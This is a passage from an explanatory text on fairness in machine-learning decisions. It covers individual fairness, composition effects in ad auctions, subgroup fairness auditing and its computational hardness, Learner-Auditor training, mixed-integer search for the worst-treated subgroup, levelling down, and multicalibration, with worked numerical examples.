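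The best reply is to drop the claim that the Lipschitz condition defines fairness. Once people have decided which differences matter, a metric combines those decisions, and violations of the condition show where a system departs from them. Fleisher finds this approach promising, but only for tasks where a coherent metric exists.

For some tasks, he argues, none does. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't choose. Let $A$ be an ideal applicant, $B$ be Bridget, and $C$ and $C^+$ be Claire before and after the second test. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal, then

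$$d(A,B) = d(A,C) \quad \text{and} \quad d(A,B) = d(A,C^+)$$

These imply that $d(A,C) = d(A,C^+)$. But Claire's application has clearly improved, so $d(A,C^+)$ must be smaller than $d(A,C)$, and no set of numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Philosophers call values *incommensurable* when no common scale can measure them, and charity and scientific achievement may be an example.

Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking, though this would put weaker limits on unequal treatment. A regulator could also accept an imperfect metric that puts Bridget and both versions of Claire at the same point. Understating distances never permits unfair treatment, as Ilvento observes, and here it would mean ignoring only 20 SAT points. It would mean ignoring much more if the committee couldn't compare applicants who differed in many important ways.

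Eva goes further in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, where he argues that group tests are at least as good as individual fairness at diagnosing bias. But individual fairness has an advantage for someone making a complaint. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that a finite amount of evidence should be enough to show any violation. Under the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough to show one if we know the distance between them and each person's chance of acceptance.

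### Fair parts, unfair system

A system can violate individual fairness even when each of its components is individually fair under the right similarity metric. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows this with two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, competing to show an ad to the same person. The household goods advertiser always wins if both bid.

Suppose two people are equally qualified, so the job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. The household advertiser bids for one of them 70% of the time and the other 10% of the time, which is fair under its own metric because they differ in how much they want household goods. The job advertisement reaches a person only when the household advertiser doesn't bid:

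$$(1-0.7)\times 0.8 = 24\% \qquad (1-0.1)\times 0.8 = 72\%$$

Two people with identical qualifications now have chances 48 percentage points apart. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, some pair of individually fair systems will violate fairness when they compete, whatever rule decides who wins.

Correcting ad delivery to pass a parity test can leave a subgroup with no job ads. Suppose there are 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, and 40 of each have young children. The job advertiser aims to reach 60% of everyone. The household advertiser then outbids it for every mother.

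| People who see the job advertisement | Mothers (40) | Other women (60) | All women | Fathers (40) | Other men (60) | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 24 | 36 | 60% | 24 | 36 | 60% |
| Household advertiser bids for mothers | 0 | 36 | 36% | 24 | 36 | 60% |
| Job advertiser bids more often for women | 0 | 60 | 60% | 24 | 36 | 60% |

In the second row, a parity test detects the problem. The job advertiser responds by bidding for every woman, which restores parity but reaches only women without young children. The result resembles the hiring policy in *Phillips*, except that the employer never decided to exclude mothers. The employer may be unable to find out what happened, because job advertisers often don't have data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect it. If the household advertiser had also outbid the job advertiser for fathers, the job advertisement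 would have reached 36% of each sex and no parents, and it would have passed a parity test by sex from the start.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose one advertiser at random before anyone bids and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If the platform chooses each advertiser half the time, and the job advertiser goes back to bidding for 60% of everyone, the job advertisement reaches 30% of mothers, fathers and everyone else. The platform can do this without changing either advertiser's system. But the job advertisement now reaches 60 people instead of 120, and the household advertisement reaches 20 mothers instead of 40.

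Similar problems arise without competition. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college gives one a 20% chance of admission and the other a 30% chance. If both apply to two colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 36% and 51%, so the gap grows to 15 points even though each college was fair. Parity can fail in the same way. If everyone in one group has a 75% chance at each college, while half of another group has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to get in, each college admits 75% of both groups. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have an offer.

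The order of decisions can also make a process unfair. Suppose an employer considers equally qualified candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability of 50%, and stops after hiring someone. The first candidate has a 50% chance of getting the job, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. People with friends at the company may hear about the job first and be considered earlier. Dwork and Ilvento show that the employer can avoid this unfairness by considering the candidates in random order. They also prove that no method can guarantee fairness if the employer must decide on each candidate as they arrive, without knowing how many will apply, and someone else can control the order.

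## Finding and repairing the worst-treated subgroup in a system's decisions

Individual fairness protects everyone, but it requires a measure of similarity between people that they may never agree on. Marginal tests need no such measure, but they protect only large groups. As a middle course, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proposes applying an ordinary test, such as demographic parity or equal false positive rates, to every subgroup in a large collection. This approach still requires someone to decide which subgroups deserve protection, but not how similar two people are.

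### Share times gap

*Subgroup fairness* compares each subgroup with the whole population. If $g$ is a subgroup and $\mathcal{G}$ is the collection, the system must satisfy

$$P(g) \times |P(D=1) - P(D=1 \mid g)| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

The subgroup's share of the population, multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, must not exceed a limit, $\gamma$. The version for false positives uses the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall one, and the subgroup's share counts only people for whom the outcome does not occur.

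The product is the number of favourable decisions that a subgroup lacks, or has in excess, as a fraction of the population. The lender from an earlier section that approved 40% of each race and each sex, but no Black women, would have these results:

| | Share of applicants | Approval rate | Gap from 40% | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5% | 0% | 40 points | 0.02 |
| Black men | 5% | 80% | 40 points | 0.02 |
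| White women | 45% | 44.4% | 4.4 points | 0.02 |
| White men | 45% | 35.6% | 4.4 points | 0.02 |

This lender would fail with a limit of 0.01, although it passes every marginal test. But all four subgroups have the same score, because each has 20 loans too many or too few out of 1,000 applicants. The total exclusion of Black women therefore scores the same as white men's shortfall of 4.4 points.

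Like the weighted metric in the earlier tests of language models, this measure gives small subgroups little protection. A subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants and has a 50-point gap contributes only 0.005. If the limit is 0.005, a lender that approves 40% of applicants can refuse everyone in any subgroup of up to 1.25% and still pass. At a bank with a million applicants, that is up to 12,500 people.

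Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can reliably estimate the approval rate of a tiny subgroup from a sample. That reason is weaker for the bank with a million applicants, which could measure the rate in a subgroup of 12,500 to within about one percentage point. An auditor with that much data should report the unweighted gap too.

### Which subgroups to protect

As with calibration, no system that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible subgroup, because the people it misjudges form a subgroup. If a court's model wrongly flags 200 of the 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, those 200 have a false positive rate of 100%. Retraining the model to protect them would move the mistakes to other defendants, who would then form a subgroup with the same rate.

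The solution is to protect only subgroups that someone could describe without knowing who the system got wrong. Kearns and colleagues build their subgroups from protected attributes alone. An auditor therefore needs people's protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the labels, but not the model's other data. Kearns and colleagues also limit the *VC dimension* of the collection of subgroups, which is the size of the largest set of people from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. A collection that could pick out any subset of the 1,000 defendants would have a VC dimension of at least 1,000, and one of its subgroups would consist of exactly the 200 people the system got wrong. When the VC dimension is small compared with the sample size, the unfairness measured in the sample will be close to the true unfairness for every subgroup.

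Researchers mostly use two kinds of subgroup collection. *Conjunctions* combine values of attributes, as in "Black women over 40". *Linear* subgroups give each attribute a weight, add up the results, and include everyone above a cut-off. With 18 attributes, the linear collection has a VC dimension of only 19, but its subgroups can be hard to interpret. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) looked for the most unevenly treated subgroup in census data on travel times. The worst conjunction was white women, while the worst linear subgroup was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms that would mean nothing to a judge or a manager.

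Either kind of collection protects only the subgroups that its attributes can describe. A lender that refuses everyone in one district would pass the fairness test unless the protected attributes included the district or something closely related to it.

### How small a subgroup an auditor can measure

Ten yes-or-no attributes produce $2^{10}$, or 1,024, complete combinations. If a lender has about 100,000 applicants and they are spread evenly, each combination contains about 100 people. The standard error of a rate near 50% is then

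$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the usual 95% margin of error is about ten points in either direction. Even if the true approval rate were exactly 50% everywhere, nearly 60 of the combinations would appear to be off by ten points or more, and the lowest would show a rate of about 34%. Reducing the margin to one point would take 10,000 people in each combination, or about ten million applicants.

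Real people are spread unevenly across combinations of protected attributes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, counted the combinations in Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 American communities. Its 18 protected attributes allow 262,144 combinations if each attribute is reduced to yes or no, but only 1,180 occur in the data. All but five of those contain at most 1% of the records, or 19 communities.

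A subgroup's gap multiplied by its share of the population is much easier to estimate than the gap itself. A subgroup with 0.1% of the population has a product of only 0.0001 when its rate is off by ten percentage points. Small subgroups therefore have little effect on this measure, whether their gaps come from sampling error or real discrimination.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a different way to deal with noise, which is to measure a gap's *significant excess*, the part that chance cannot explain at a chosen level of confidence. With a ten-point margin of error, a subgroup with a 15-point gap has an excess of five points, and one with an eight-point gap has an excess of zero. The paper also describes SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises gaps supported by strong statistical evidence. Other methods treat noise as unfairness and can sacrifice accuracy to correct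 gaps that don't exist. In the paper's experiments, SAFER offered better combinations of accuracy and fairness than those methods when subgroups were small.

An excess of zero doesn't show that a system is fair, though. A subgroup of 100 people with a true gap of eight points would usually have an excess of zero. An auditor who suspects a problem should collect more decisions about the subgroup, perhaps by combining several years of records.

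### Auditing as a prediction problem

A computer can easily check 1,024 combinations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and a linear collection contains infinitely many subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* shows that an auditor can try to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone instead of checking each subgroup.

Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants. If it treats every subgroup alike, knowing someone's race, sex and age doesn't help to predict the decision, and no rule based on them will be right more than half the time. Now suppose the lender approves only 20% of one subgroup, which makes up 10% of applicants. It must approve 53.3% of everyone else to reach 50% overall. A rule that predicts refusal for the subgroup and approval for everyone else is right 80% of the time inside the subgroup and 53.3%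 of the time outside it, for an overall accuracy of 56%. In general, when the approval rate is 50%,

$$\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2 \times \text{share} \times \text{gap}$$

The share times the gap is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, and the rule's accuracy is higher than guessing by twice that, or 0.06. The most accurate rule therefore identifies the subgroup with the largest violation. If the approval rate isn't 50%, the auditor can give approved and refused applicants equal total weight without changing the ranking of subgroups. To audit false positive rates, the auditor uses only people for whom the outcome did not occur.

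Computer scientists call this prediction task *weak agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means that the collection need not contain a rule that predicts the decisions perfectly. "Weak" means that if some rule in the collection beats guessing by a given margin, the method only has to find one that beats it by a smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that anyone who can solve this task can audit for subgroup fairness, and vice versa, with some loss of precision each way.

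Because agnostic learning is hard, the equivalence implies that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find the worst subgroup, even among conjunctions or linear subgroups. That result allows for very unusual populations, but in 2024 Daniel Hsu, Jizhou Huang and Brendan Juba proved that auditing linear subgroups remains hard when the attributes follow ordinary bell curves. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to an even simpler collection, in which every subgroup contains exactly half the population. With enough attributes, no efficient method can guarantee finding a subgroup with even 1% of the worst subgroup's unfairness.

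Their proof assumes that computers can't quickly distinguish equations that have a hidden solution and small random errors from purely random numbers. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption to keep messages secret. In the proof, the decisions follow a hidden pattern that favours one half of the population. A developer could in principle use such a pattern to discriminate, and no efficient audit would detect it, though there is no evidence that anyone has done this.

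Most systems are not built to defeat an auditor. Logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often predict well on real data despite similar hardness results. If one of them can predict a lender's decisions from protected attributes, the lender is treating some subgroup differently. The auditor can then confirm this by calculating the subgroup's approval rate, ideally on people whose data was not used in the search. Failing to find such a subgroup is only weak evidence that none exists, because another method might have found one.

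### Training as a game

The same idea helps developers build fairer systems. Kearns and colleagues describe training as a game between two algorithms, the Learner, which tries to reduce errors, and the Auditor, which looks for unfairness. For false positive rates, a simple version works like this:

1. The Learner trains the most accurate model it can find, with no fairness requirement.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds the limit, the Auditor adds a penalty for it.
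3. The Learner trains another model, which minimises errors plus the average of the penalties so far.
4. The Auditor searches again, this time using the average behaviour of all the models so far, and penalises whichever subgroup is now worst.
5. The two algorithms repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. In the experiments, the largest penalty was 10. Suppose all of it applies to a subgroup that has too high a false positive rate and contains 10% of the people for whom the outcome does not occur. A false positive inside the subgroup then counts ten times as much as usual, and one outside it doesn't count at all. The new model will probably overcorrect or move the mistakes to a different subgroup, so the Auditor has to search again.

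The final system consists of the whole collection of models and draws one at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore get different results, and the fairness guarantee applies to the average over the draws.

At the game's equilibrium, neither algorithm can do better by changing its strategy, and the Learner's mixture is the most accurate one that stays within the limit for every subgroup. One version of the method provably gets close to this equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds. Its Learner uses *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, which adds random noise to the accumulated penalties before choosing the best model. A polynomial number of rounds can still be very large. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 66 billion.

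The researchers' experiments instead used *Fictitious Play*, in which each algorithm makes its best response to the other's average past behaviour. Each round is much quicker and involves no random noise, but mathematicians have proved only that the method converges eventually. Both guarantees also assume that each algorithm solves its own task perfectly, which the hardness results rule out in general, so the researchers used linear regression as an approximation.

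### What fairness cost in the experiments

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* tests the method on the Communities and Crime dataset. The task is to predict which communities are in the top 30% for violent crime, so a model that always predicts low crime is wrong 30% of the time. The 18 protected attributes include the shares of residents and police officers from different racial groups, the average incomes of those groups, and the share of residents who speak little English. Most runs had settled after about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no unfairness that the Auditor could detect.

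*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* repeats the experiment and adds three datasets. It also compares the method with one that equalises false positive rates for each protected attribute separately.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Result of training for subgroup fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 as errors rose from 12% to 16% |
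| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Each reduction in unfairness cost about the same amount of accuracy |
| Adult (income of $50,000 or more) | 2,021 | 3 | Some reductions were cheap, but training had not settled after about 180,000 rounds |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Unfairness fell to zero as errors rose by two percentage points |

For a subgroup with a 10% share, the reduction in the first row means cutting a 26-point gap in false positive rates to less than five points. It also adds about 80 mistakes among the 1,994 communities. Judging by the earlier experiment, removing the remaining unfairness would roughly double the number of added mistakes, so a developer may reasonably leave some unfairness in place.

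Equalising the rates for single attributes left much more subgroup unfairness than the game did on three of the four datasets. On the Student data, it reduced subgroup unfairness to 0.002 at best and raised errors by more than three points. On Law School, it did almost as well as the game. Law School's small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, because Adult has even fewer and the difference there was large.

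The researchers also checked whether their Auditor was missing unfair subgroups. They reduced the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and calculated the unfairness of 400 linear subgroups directly. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had an unfairness above 0.02, and predominantly white communities had too many false positives. By the seventh round the bias had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. After 1,301 rounds, no subgroup had an unfairness above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the Auditor works with two attributes, but searching over 18 is much harder.

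The researchers measured all of these results on the same records they used for training, so a developer should expect more unfairness among new people, especially with a dataset as small as the one covering 396 students.

### Searches that can prove a subgroup is the worst

Unlike regression, mixed-integer optimisation can sometimes establish whether any subgroup is treated worse than the one an auditor has found. The auditor describes the search as a set of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include "female" in the subgroup's definition, together with equations that determine who belongs. A solver can then rule out many combinations at once by showing that none has a larger violation than the worst found so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no conjunction in the data has a larger violation than the one it returns.

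Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, use this method with a slightly different measure. *Maximum subgroup discrepancy* is the largest difference between a subgroup's share of approved people and its share of refused people:

$$\max_{g} \; |P(g \mid D=1) - P(g \mid D=0)|$$

At the lender with 1,000 applicants, Black women are 0% of the 400 people approved and 8.3% of the 600 refused, a discrepancy of 8.3 points. The researchers later proved that the discrepancy always equals share times gap divided by the product of the approval and refusal rates, here 0.02 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6). Since the divisor is the same for every subgroup, both measures identify the same subgroup as the worst treated. The discrepancy has the same weakness for small subgroups, but it can also compare two datasets, such as a company's training data and the census.

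Němeček and colleagues prove that the sample needed to estimate the discrepancy grows only in proportion to the number of yes-or-no attributes. Going from ten attributes to 20 multiplies the number of possible subgroups by 59,049, but the sample needed for the same guarantee less than doubles. But the guarantee is loose. With ten attributes and 10,000 people each in the approved and refused groups, the true discrepancy could still be 14 points larger than the measured one. In tests on ten sets of US census data, some with more than five billion possible subgroups, the estimates varied much less than that. In all but 13 runs, the solver found the worst subgroup of at least ten people, and proved it was the worst, within ten minutes. A free Python toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), includes the method and can also test whether one named subgroup is within a chosen tolerance.

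Němeček and colleagues (2026) compare their solver with GerryFair, the program that Kearns and colleagues released for their own method. In samples of 50,000 people, the solver consistently found linear subgroups with more unfairness than those GerryFair found, even though it ran out of time before proving that its subgroups were the worst. GerryFair could therefore report that a system is within the limit when it isn't.

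The paper also describes a way to train models with the solver. The developer sets a strict limit on unfairness rather than penalizing it. Whenever the solver finds a promising model, a second search looks for a subgroup that violates the limit. If it finds one, the developer adds a constraint for that subgroup alone and the solver continues. Most subgroups never need a constraint, because correcting the worst few brings the others within the limit. In the experiments, training never needed more than 47 constraints, although one dataset had 56 million possible subgroups.

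These models were only slightly less accurate than models with no fairness requirement. On people outside the training data, unfairness was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. With a limit of 0.01, that would allow a gap of up to 15 percentage points for a subgroup with a 10% share. The method produces one fixed model, so identical people get identical decisions. So far, it works only for simple models such as linear classifiers and short lists of rules. For conjunctions, someone must divide age and income into bands, and the boundaries can affect which subgroup looks worst.

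### Training against one adversary

Kim and colleagues designed their method, DRAF, for larger numbers of attributes and more flexible models. It trains the main model against a second model, called a *discriminator*, that predicts people's subgroups from their scores. If the discriminator fails, the scores have similar distributions across subgroups, so approval rates should be similar at any threshold. Earlier methods of this kind could need a separate discriminator for every subgroup. DRAF needs only one, because it trains the discriminator on a weighted mixture of all the subgroups and adjusts the weights to expose the largest difference.

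DRAF leaves out tiny subgroups. In the Communities and Crime experiment, the developer's minimum size was 1% of the data, so only five complete combinations qualified. The method also protects each attribute on its own and every pair of attributes, which matters because small contributions to the measure can add up across combinations. Suppose women make up half the population and divide into 512 equal combinations, each with an approval rate ten points too low. Each combination contributes only about 0.0001 to the measure, but women as a whole contribute 0.05.

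On datasets with few sparse subgroups, DRAF performed about as well as GerryFair. On Communities and Crime, it did better at equalising approval rates for single attributes. This comparison may be unfair to GerryFair, since Kim and colleagues describe it as limiting gaps only for complete combinations of attributes, while the collections of subgroups that Kearns and colleagues propose can include women as a whole. DRAF has a clearer advantage when some people's protected attributes are missing, because it can still use the known ones, whereas GerryFair has to discard those people's records.

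Kim and colleagues found that lowering the minimum subgroup size still did not guarantee fairness for the smallest subgroups. To protect such a subgroup, an auditor will need more data about it, whichever training method the developer uses.

### Equality by making people worse off

A developer can always satisfy subgroup fairness by treating everyone equally badly. A lender that refuses every applicant, for example, has no gaps between subgroups. Kearns and colleagues use this fact to show that their training problem always has a solution. Their method looks for the most accurate solution, so it will rarely choose one this extreme, but it can still close a gap by harming the people who were better off.

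*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that such levelling down, which also appeared in the tests of Meta's advertising system, does nothing for the group that was worse off. Suppose a screening system detects 70% of cancers in one subgroup and 90% in everyone else. The hospital could equalise the rates in several ways:

| | Subgroup: detected out of 100 | Everyone else: detected out of 900 | Total detected |
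|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 70 | 810 | 880 |
| Lower everyone else to 70% | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Meet at 80% | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Raise the subgroup to 90% | 90 | 810 | 900 |

All three changes would pass the test. Lowering everyone else's detection rate to 70% misses 180 more cancers and helps nobody. Setting both rates at 80% finds ten more cancers in the subgroup and misses 90 more elsewhere. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, the solution that loses the least accuracy usually raises detection for the worse-off group and lowers it for the better-off one. Raising the subgroup's rate to 90% may require better data or a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms in that subgroup, but it wouldn't worsen detection for other patients.

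The definition of subgroup fairness encourages levelling down because it ignores the direction of the gap. If the overall false positive rate is 20% and a subgroup with a 10% share has a rate of 5%, the gap multiplied by the share is 0.015. With a limit of 0.005, the Auditor would penalise the model until it wrongly flagged more people in that subgroup or fewer elsewhere. Counting only subgroups that do worse than average would not completely solve the problem, since the model could still shrink their gap by raising the average false positive rate.

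Some training methods minimise the error of the worst-off group instead of the difference between groups, so making other people worse off doesn't help. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* points out that these methods can't distinguish a real problem from sampling noise, so a tiny subgroup with a few unlucky results could determine how the whole model behaves.

Levelling down is easier to defend when the decision-maker has a fixed number of places to give out. If an employer can interview only 50 people, interviewing more from one subgroup means interviewing fewer from another. A cancer test has no such limit, so results for one subgroup can get worse without improving for another. An auditor should therefore ask for every subgroup's rates before and after a correction, as well as the remaining gap. The total error rates in the Communities and Crime experiments don't show which communities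 the additional mistakes affected, or how many of those mistakes were failures to flag high-crime communities.

Even a correction that helps the intended subgroup can hurt people whom the data don't identify. Němeček and colleagues give the example of a pay gap between men and women that arises partly because women do more caregiving. If the data don't record who is a caregiver, a developer can close the gap only by adjusting for sex. Male caregivers have the same disadvantage but get no adjustment, and may end up worse off than before.

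## Correcting risk scores for many subgroups at once

Subgroup fairness compares approval rates or error rates, so a developer can satisfy it by levelling down, which means making results worse for people who were doing well. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, compares scores with outcomes within each subgroup and requires calibration in every subgroup in a large collection. Closing a gap between scores and outcomes makes the scores more accurate, which leaves much less room for levelling down.

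### The definition and a weaker version

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the collection of subgroups and $\alpha$ a small tolerance. A score $S$ is multicalibrated if

$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid S=s, g) - s\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

The full definition lets a developer leave out up to a share $\alpha$ of each subgroup, because too few people may have a particular score for anyone to check it. It limits the gap itself, whereas subgroup fairness limits a gap multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. A small subgroup therefore gets the same protection as a large one, provided it exceeds a minimum size that the developer chooses.

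*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition that ignores score levels. It requires only that each subgroup's average score be close to the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs:

$$\bigl|E[S \mid g] - P(Y=1 \mid g)\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Suppose a lender gives 2,000 applicants a score of either 30% or 80% for their chance of repaying, and 400 of them have never borrowed before:

| Score | First-time borrowers (of whom repay) | Other applicants (of whom repay) | All applicants (of whom repay) |
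|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 (120) | 800 (180) | 1,000 (300) |
| 80% | 200 (100) | 800 (700) | 1,000 (800) |
| **Average score** | **55%** | **55%** | **55%** |
| **Repayment rate** | **55%** | **55%** | **55%** |

The scores are calibrated for applicants as a whole, and they satisfy multiaccuracy for first-time borrowers and for everyone else. But 60% of the first-time borrowers with a score of 30% repay, while 50% of those with a score of 80% do. A lender with a threshold of 50% would approve the half of first-time borrowers who are less likely to repay and refuse the rest. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires each score to match the repayment rate of the first-time borrowers who receive it.

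### Which subgroups belong in the collection

As with subgroup fairness, the collection can't include every possible subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the developer responsible only for subgroups that someone could have identified beforehand from the available data, using a computation of limited complexity. The collection might contain every subgroup that a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree can describe.

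They illustrate the reasoning with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that 80% was far too high for the two sunny days, but nobody could have told those days from the others in advance, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

This limit still leaves enough subgroups to stop much of the averaging described earlier. The redlining bank passed calibration tests by race and by district, although it gave South applicants with a 5% risk of default a score of 30%. If the collection includes combinations of district, income and debt, the bank fails. To pass, it has to give South applicants with steady incomes and little debt scores close to 5%. Nobody has to name income or district as a protected attribute, because the collection's subgroups can depend on any information in the data. Kearns and colleagues,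 by contrast, protect only subgroups defined by protected attributes.

The bank could still give an average score to people who look the same in its data. If it never recorded incomes, it couldn't use its records to identify South applicants with steady incomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they don't claim to correct biased data or the effects of past discrimination on people's real circumstances. They think multicalibration suits cases where accurate prediction is the right aim, such as a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering Ashkenazi customers' scores to equalise error rates would mislead them about their health. Multicalibration instead requires the testing company to study both populations closely enough to predict accurately in each, even if false positives remain more common in one.

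### Finding errors and correcting them

The algorithm that produces multicalibrated scores is simple:

1. It starts with an existing model's scores, or gives everyone a score of 50%, and divides the scores into narrow bands.
2. In each subgroup and band that contains enough people, it compares the average score with the share of people for whom the outcome occurred.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts the scores of everyone in that subgroup and band by the difference.
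4. It repeats the comparison and correction until no such difference remains, then gives everyone in a band the band's average score.

Of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 30%, 300 repay. Among the 200 who are first-time borrowers, 120 repay, so the algorithm raises their scores to 60%. The other 800 still have a score of 30%, but only 180 of them repay, so it lowers their scores to 22.5%.

The algorithm's progress is easiest to see in the total squared error. This is the sum of the squared differences between each person's outcome and score, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0.

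| | People | Repay | Old score | New score | Squared error before | Squared error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time borrowers | 200 | 120 | 30% | 60% | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| Other applicants | 800 | 180 | 30% | 22.5% | 144 | 139.5 | 4.5 |

Whenever the algorithm moves a set of people from a shared score to their actual repayment rate,

$$\text{reduction in squared error} = \text{number of people} \times (\text{change in score})^2$$

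which gives $200 \times 0.3^2 = 18$ for the first correction and $800 \times 0.075^2 = 4.5$ for the second.

One correction often makes another necessary. The scores of the 1,000 people at 30% were calibrated overall until the algorithm raised the scores of the 200 first-time borrowers, which left the other 800 people's scores miscalibrated. The first-time borrowers also join anyone who already had a score of 60%, which can make that group's scores miscalibrated too. When subgroups overlap, correcting women's scores may make the scores of people under 40 less accurate. But the algorithm can't repeat the same cycle of corrections forever, because every correction lowers the total squared error, which can't fall below zero.

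The same reasoning limits the number of corrections. Suppose 100,000 people all start with a score of 50%, for a total squared error of 25,000. If the algorithm corrects scores only when those of at least 1,000 people are off by at least five percentage points on average, each correction reduces the total error by at least 2.5. The algorithm can then make at most 10,000 corrections, however many subgroups the collection contains.

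### Whether accuracy suffers

Each correction here reduces both the gap and the squared error, whereas in the experiments on subgroup fairness, smaller gaps came with more mistakes. A developer can therefore correct an accurate model for many subgroups without making it less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final scores can have an average squared error at most $6\alpha$ above that of the best model in any set the developer wants to match. This allowance covers rounding and the tolerance. It is fairly loose, since a tolerance of 0.01 allows an extra 0.06, and the average squared error in the example was only 0.21 before the corrections. The researchers also prove that if the corrections change a model's scores substantially, the new scores must be more accurate.

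These guarantees assume that the algorithm can measure repayment rates well. With data on only a few people, it may correct an error that doesn't exist. Suppose ten people each have a 30% chance of repaying and a score of 30%, but five of them happen to repay. Raising their scores to 50% lowers the total squared error on the existing records by 0.4, but raises the expected total for ten new people with the same chance of repaying by 0.4.

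Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, report that this kind of overfitting creates a trade-off between calibrating subgroups and predicting well overall, and that stopping the algorithm early helps control it. Their version proposes corrections using one set of records and measures the remaining errors on another. Their simulations also show that an accurate model may need correcting. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was often more accurate overall than a simple linear model but could be more biased for subgroups defined by sex and ethnicity.

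### The size of the model and the search for errors

The corrected model consists of the original model and a list of corrections. To score a new person, a computer goes through the list in order, checks whether the person belongs to each subgroup and has a score in the relevant band, and adjusts the score if so. If checking membership of a subgroup takes a circuit of size $s$, and every subgroup makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, the whole model needs a circuit of size proportional to

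$$\frac{s}{\alpha^4 \gamma}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of subgroups or the complexity of the real pattern of risk. But in the worst case, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a minimum share of 10%, the model could still be about 100,000 times the size of a single membership check, ignoring constants.

The basic algorithm checks every subgroup for errors, so it takes longer as the collection grows. A developer can speed up the search by training an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the model's errors within each score band. If this succeeds, the developer can use the predictions to adjust the scores, even when they don't match any one subgroup in the collection. Predicting these errors is the weak agnostic learning task from the previous section. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient method for either this task or multicalibration gives an efficient method for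 the other, so multicalibration is also hard in the worst case.

Reusing the same records for every check can also make the algorithm fit quirks of the sample, because each correction changes who is in which band and later checks therefore depend on earlier results. The original method limits this by revealing as little as possible about the records. The algorithm receives the observed rate, with some random noise added, only when that rate is far from the band's average. Otherwise, it receives only confirmation that the two are close enough.

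### How much data it takes

Most of the results from 2026 use a different measure of error, $\varepsilon$. To calculate it, multiply each subgroup's average gap between scores and outcomes by its share of the population, then take the largest product. This measure gives small subgroups less protection, as subgroup fairness does. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the scores of a subgroup with a 5% share could be off by an average of 20 percentage points.

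By this measure, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records a developer needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate applies when the number of subgroups increases, even slowly, as the developer demands greater precision. For calibration on the population as a whole, the number of records grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the developer can give everyone the overall base rate as a score. The rate is also $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any fixed number of subgroups $k$, because they divide the population into at most $2^k$ non-overlapping cells and the developer can give everyone in a cell that cell's average. This method becomes impractical as $k$ grows, since 20 subgroups can produce more than a million cells.

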